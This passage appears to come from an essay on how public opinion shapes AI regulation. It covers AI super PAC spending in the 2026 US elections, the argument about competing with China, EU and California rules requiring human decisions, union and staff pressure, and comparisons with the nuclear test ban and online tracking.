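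Companies and investors on both sides of the argument about AI regulation spent a total of $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

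Leading the Future and Public First had their largest fight over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who ran in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that, the industry became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Campaign-finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. In the most expensive of those races, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

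So money did not override public opinion where voters were paying attention. It may have more influence afterwards, when legislators draft definitions and exemptions that few voters will read. Legislators who saw what Bores faced might also decide not to sponsor a bill, which would not show up in election results.

### The argument that restraint helps China

The most prominent objection to restraint is that it would let China overtake the United States. In September, after Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down, President Trump said he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins with AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted a need for some rules but named none. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive, and thought significant safety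 laws were unlikely before a major incident.

This argument can stop a bill without persuading most voters, because a president who accepts it can veto what both houses of Congress have passed. In the polls described earlier, fewer than half of voters rate competition with China highly, and voters choose safety rules over America's lead when asked to weigh the two.

The argument is strongest for the most powerful models and for weapons, where a lead might bring military superiority. It is much weaker for most of the decisions that the public wants people to make. Keeping people on parole boards, for example, doesn't slow down an AI laboratory. China itself restrains some delegation, at least on paper. Under Article 24 of its 2021 Personal Information Protection Law, people can refuse a decision that has a major effect on their rights if a company made it solely by automated means. If the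 United States adopted the same provision, American firms would face a rule that Chinese law already applies to Chinese firms.

### Where the public got limits

Some limits on AI have come quickly. In September 2026, Education Week reported that the two largest American school districts had announced bans on generative AI for students. New York City's covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles declared a moratorium for all students. On 2 December, a European Union ban began to apply to "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake naked images of real people, and to AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

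Both were responses to harms that parents can picture, and neither costs most businesses anything. A school district can also act without asking a rival district to do the same. But these bans mostly restrict what individuals do with AI and do not stop institutions from delegating decisions to it.

A few laws restrain delegation to AI. Since January 2025, California has required that a doctor or another qualified health professional make the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. The law followed news reports and lawsuits about insurers whose software had allegedly cut off care for elderly patients. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime.

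California's law requires every insurer it covers to have doctors review refusals, so an insurer that pays for these reviews doesn't lose customers to one that doesn't. But the law can't ensure that the doctors read the files. A doctor who signs hundreds of refusals a day has only nominal control, and to detect this, regulators would have to check how long each review took.

### Where limits have slipped

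The European amendment that banned nudification apps also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and it wanted to reduce the burden on European business.

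One amendment thus tightened the rules on nudification apps and delayed oversight duties. Hardly any European company depends on these apps, and their victims know what happened to them. Oversight duties would cost thousands of employers money, and a job applicant protected by them might never know it. Large majorities of Europeans want careful oversight of AI even if it constrains developers, but that did not prevent the delay. The duties have not been repealed, however, and if they apply in 2027, the public will have waited 16 months for most of them.

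California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, calling it too broad. The state had adopted a law requiring a human decision-maker in health insurance a year earlier, so voters' general attitude to AI can't explain the different outcomes. The insurance law applied to one heavily regulated industry, while the employment bill would have applied to nearly every employer in the state.

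In Congress, both sides have mostly blocked each other. In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump later ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. It would have let the government block a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording.

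Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that Democrats are stressing the need to regulate AI. The new Congress meets in January 2027, but to pass a law they would need either the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. If Trump refuses to sign, a majority of voters, and even a majority of legislators, may have to wait until at least 2029 for regulation.

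Some opponents have turned to the courts instead. On 12 November, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*, 2026). They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, and they cite the companies' own warnings that AI could destroy humanity. The case relies on California's law against unfair business practices.

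An order against all five companies would solve part of the competitive problem, because none of them could gain by continuing while the others stopped. Companies outside the case, including those in China, could still go ahead. The plaintiffs could win or lose regardless of whether a majority of the public wants a slowdown, because the judge has to decide whether the companies broke the law.

### Europe's right to a human decision

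Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation has given Europeans the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The standard example is a refusal of credit.

The right has three exceptions. A company may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene.

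The word "solely" could have made the right worthless, since an employer could pay someone to click "approve". Courts have partly prevented this. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for several drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic. Later that year, in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that produces credit scores for lenders, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

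But no court can check every approval, and a person has to suspect that software decided her case before she can challenge it. Few people will bring a challenge. If one rejected applicant in 100 asks for a human review, software still makes the final decision for the other 99. And the person who reviews the hundredth case may simply trust the software.

Governments can narrow the right too. Britain kept it after leaving the EU, but a 2025 law allows most solely automated decisions as long as people can contest them, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records. Letting people contest a decision afterwards costs companies less than involving a person beforehand. It protects people who can recognise a mistake, but it doesn't satisfy those who wanted a person to make the decision in the first place.

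### Customers, unions and staff

People who can't get a law passed may be able to pressure an institution directly. In 2025, after Duolingo sent staff a memo about putting AI first, some users announced that they were deleting the app. The chief executive responded that he had not given enough context and did not see AI as replacing employees' work. He later partly blamed the backlash for slower user growth, though daily users still rose by about 40 per cent over the year to mid-2025. The backlash changed the company's public statements, but the company kept expanding its use of AI.

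Film and television writers achieved more with a strike. In 2023, about 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America stopped work for 148 days, partly over AI. Their new three-year contract barred studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts and from requiring writers to use it. A writer could still choose to use AI with the studio's consent.

The writers had advantages that most workers lack. Studios could not quickly replace them, and the writers negotiated with all the major studios at once, so a studio that accepted the terms did not fall behind its main rivals. A union at a single call centre would have to worry about its employer losing contracts to a non-union competitor. The writers' protection also depends on studios still needing them when each contract expires, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to erode that kind of leverage.

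Staff can refuse to build or support a system even without a strong union. Microsoft employees protested for months against the company's work for the Israeli military, and Microsoft fired several of them. In September 2025, after the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, the company cut off the unit's access to some of its cloud and AI services. Microsoft credited the newspaper's reporting, so it is hard to tell how much the protests contributed. The Guardian also reported that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon, which suggests the refusal limited Microsoft more than it limited the military.

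### Two older technologies

Public opposition has restrained dangerous technology before. In the 1950s, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested nuclear weapons in the open air, and the wind carried radioactive fallout around the world. Scientists found radioactive strontium in milk and baby teeth, and protests spread. In 1963, the three governments signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

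Online tracking is a less encouraging precedent. Companies record what people read and buy, mostly to sell advertising. Pew Research Center found in 2019 that 81 per cent of Americans thought the risks of companies collecting data about them outweighed the benefits. That majority has not stopped the practice, and Congress has never passed a general privacy law. Europe did pass one, but tracking continues there too, usually after people click "accept" on a consent notice.

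| | **Nuclear tests in the open air** | **Online tracking** |
|---|---|---|
| **Could people see the harm?** | Yes, in milk and children's teeth | Rarely |
| **How many had to stop?** | Three governments at first | Thousands of companies |
| **What would stopping cost?** | Little, because tests could continue underground | Much of the income from targeted advertising |
| **Could others check?** | Yes, from a distance | Only with access to company systems |

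The treaty's limits suggest that it mattered a great deal how much governments had to give up and whether they could check compliance. The governments had first discussed banning all tests, but the United States wanted inspections to detect underground explosions, and the Soviet Union would not accept as many as it asked for. So they banned only the tests they could detect from afar and left underground testing legal. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Opposition had ended the fallout from their tests but not the arms race. France and China did not sign, and kept testing in the open air until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

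The two cases differ on all four conditions, so they can't show which one is essential. A later episode in online tracking provides a little more evidence. In 2021, Apple began to require apps on its phones to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many users refused, and Meta, which owns Facebook, estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue the following year. The harm was no easier to see than before, and stopping was expensive for the advertisers. But this time one company controlled the phones and lost little by acting, and users only had to tap a button to refuse.

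Visible harm may therefore be unnecessary when a single gatekeeper can impose a rule on everyone. In share trading, exchanges can do this. In hiring and lending, a government has to impose the rule, and voters have to want it strongly enough to overcome the objections of every affected business.

Outsiders can't easily check AI weapons, which makes them more like underground nuclear tests than open-air ones. Delegation in a company or a benefits office is as hard to see as online tracking, but a national government can send inspectors and demand records without a treaty. It can also make the harm more visible by requiring employers to tell rejected applicants when software made the decision, as most Americans say employers should. Applicants who object to such decisions would then know when they had been subject to one.
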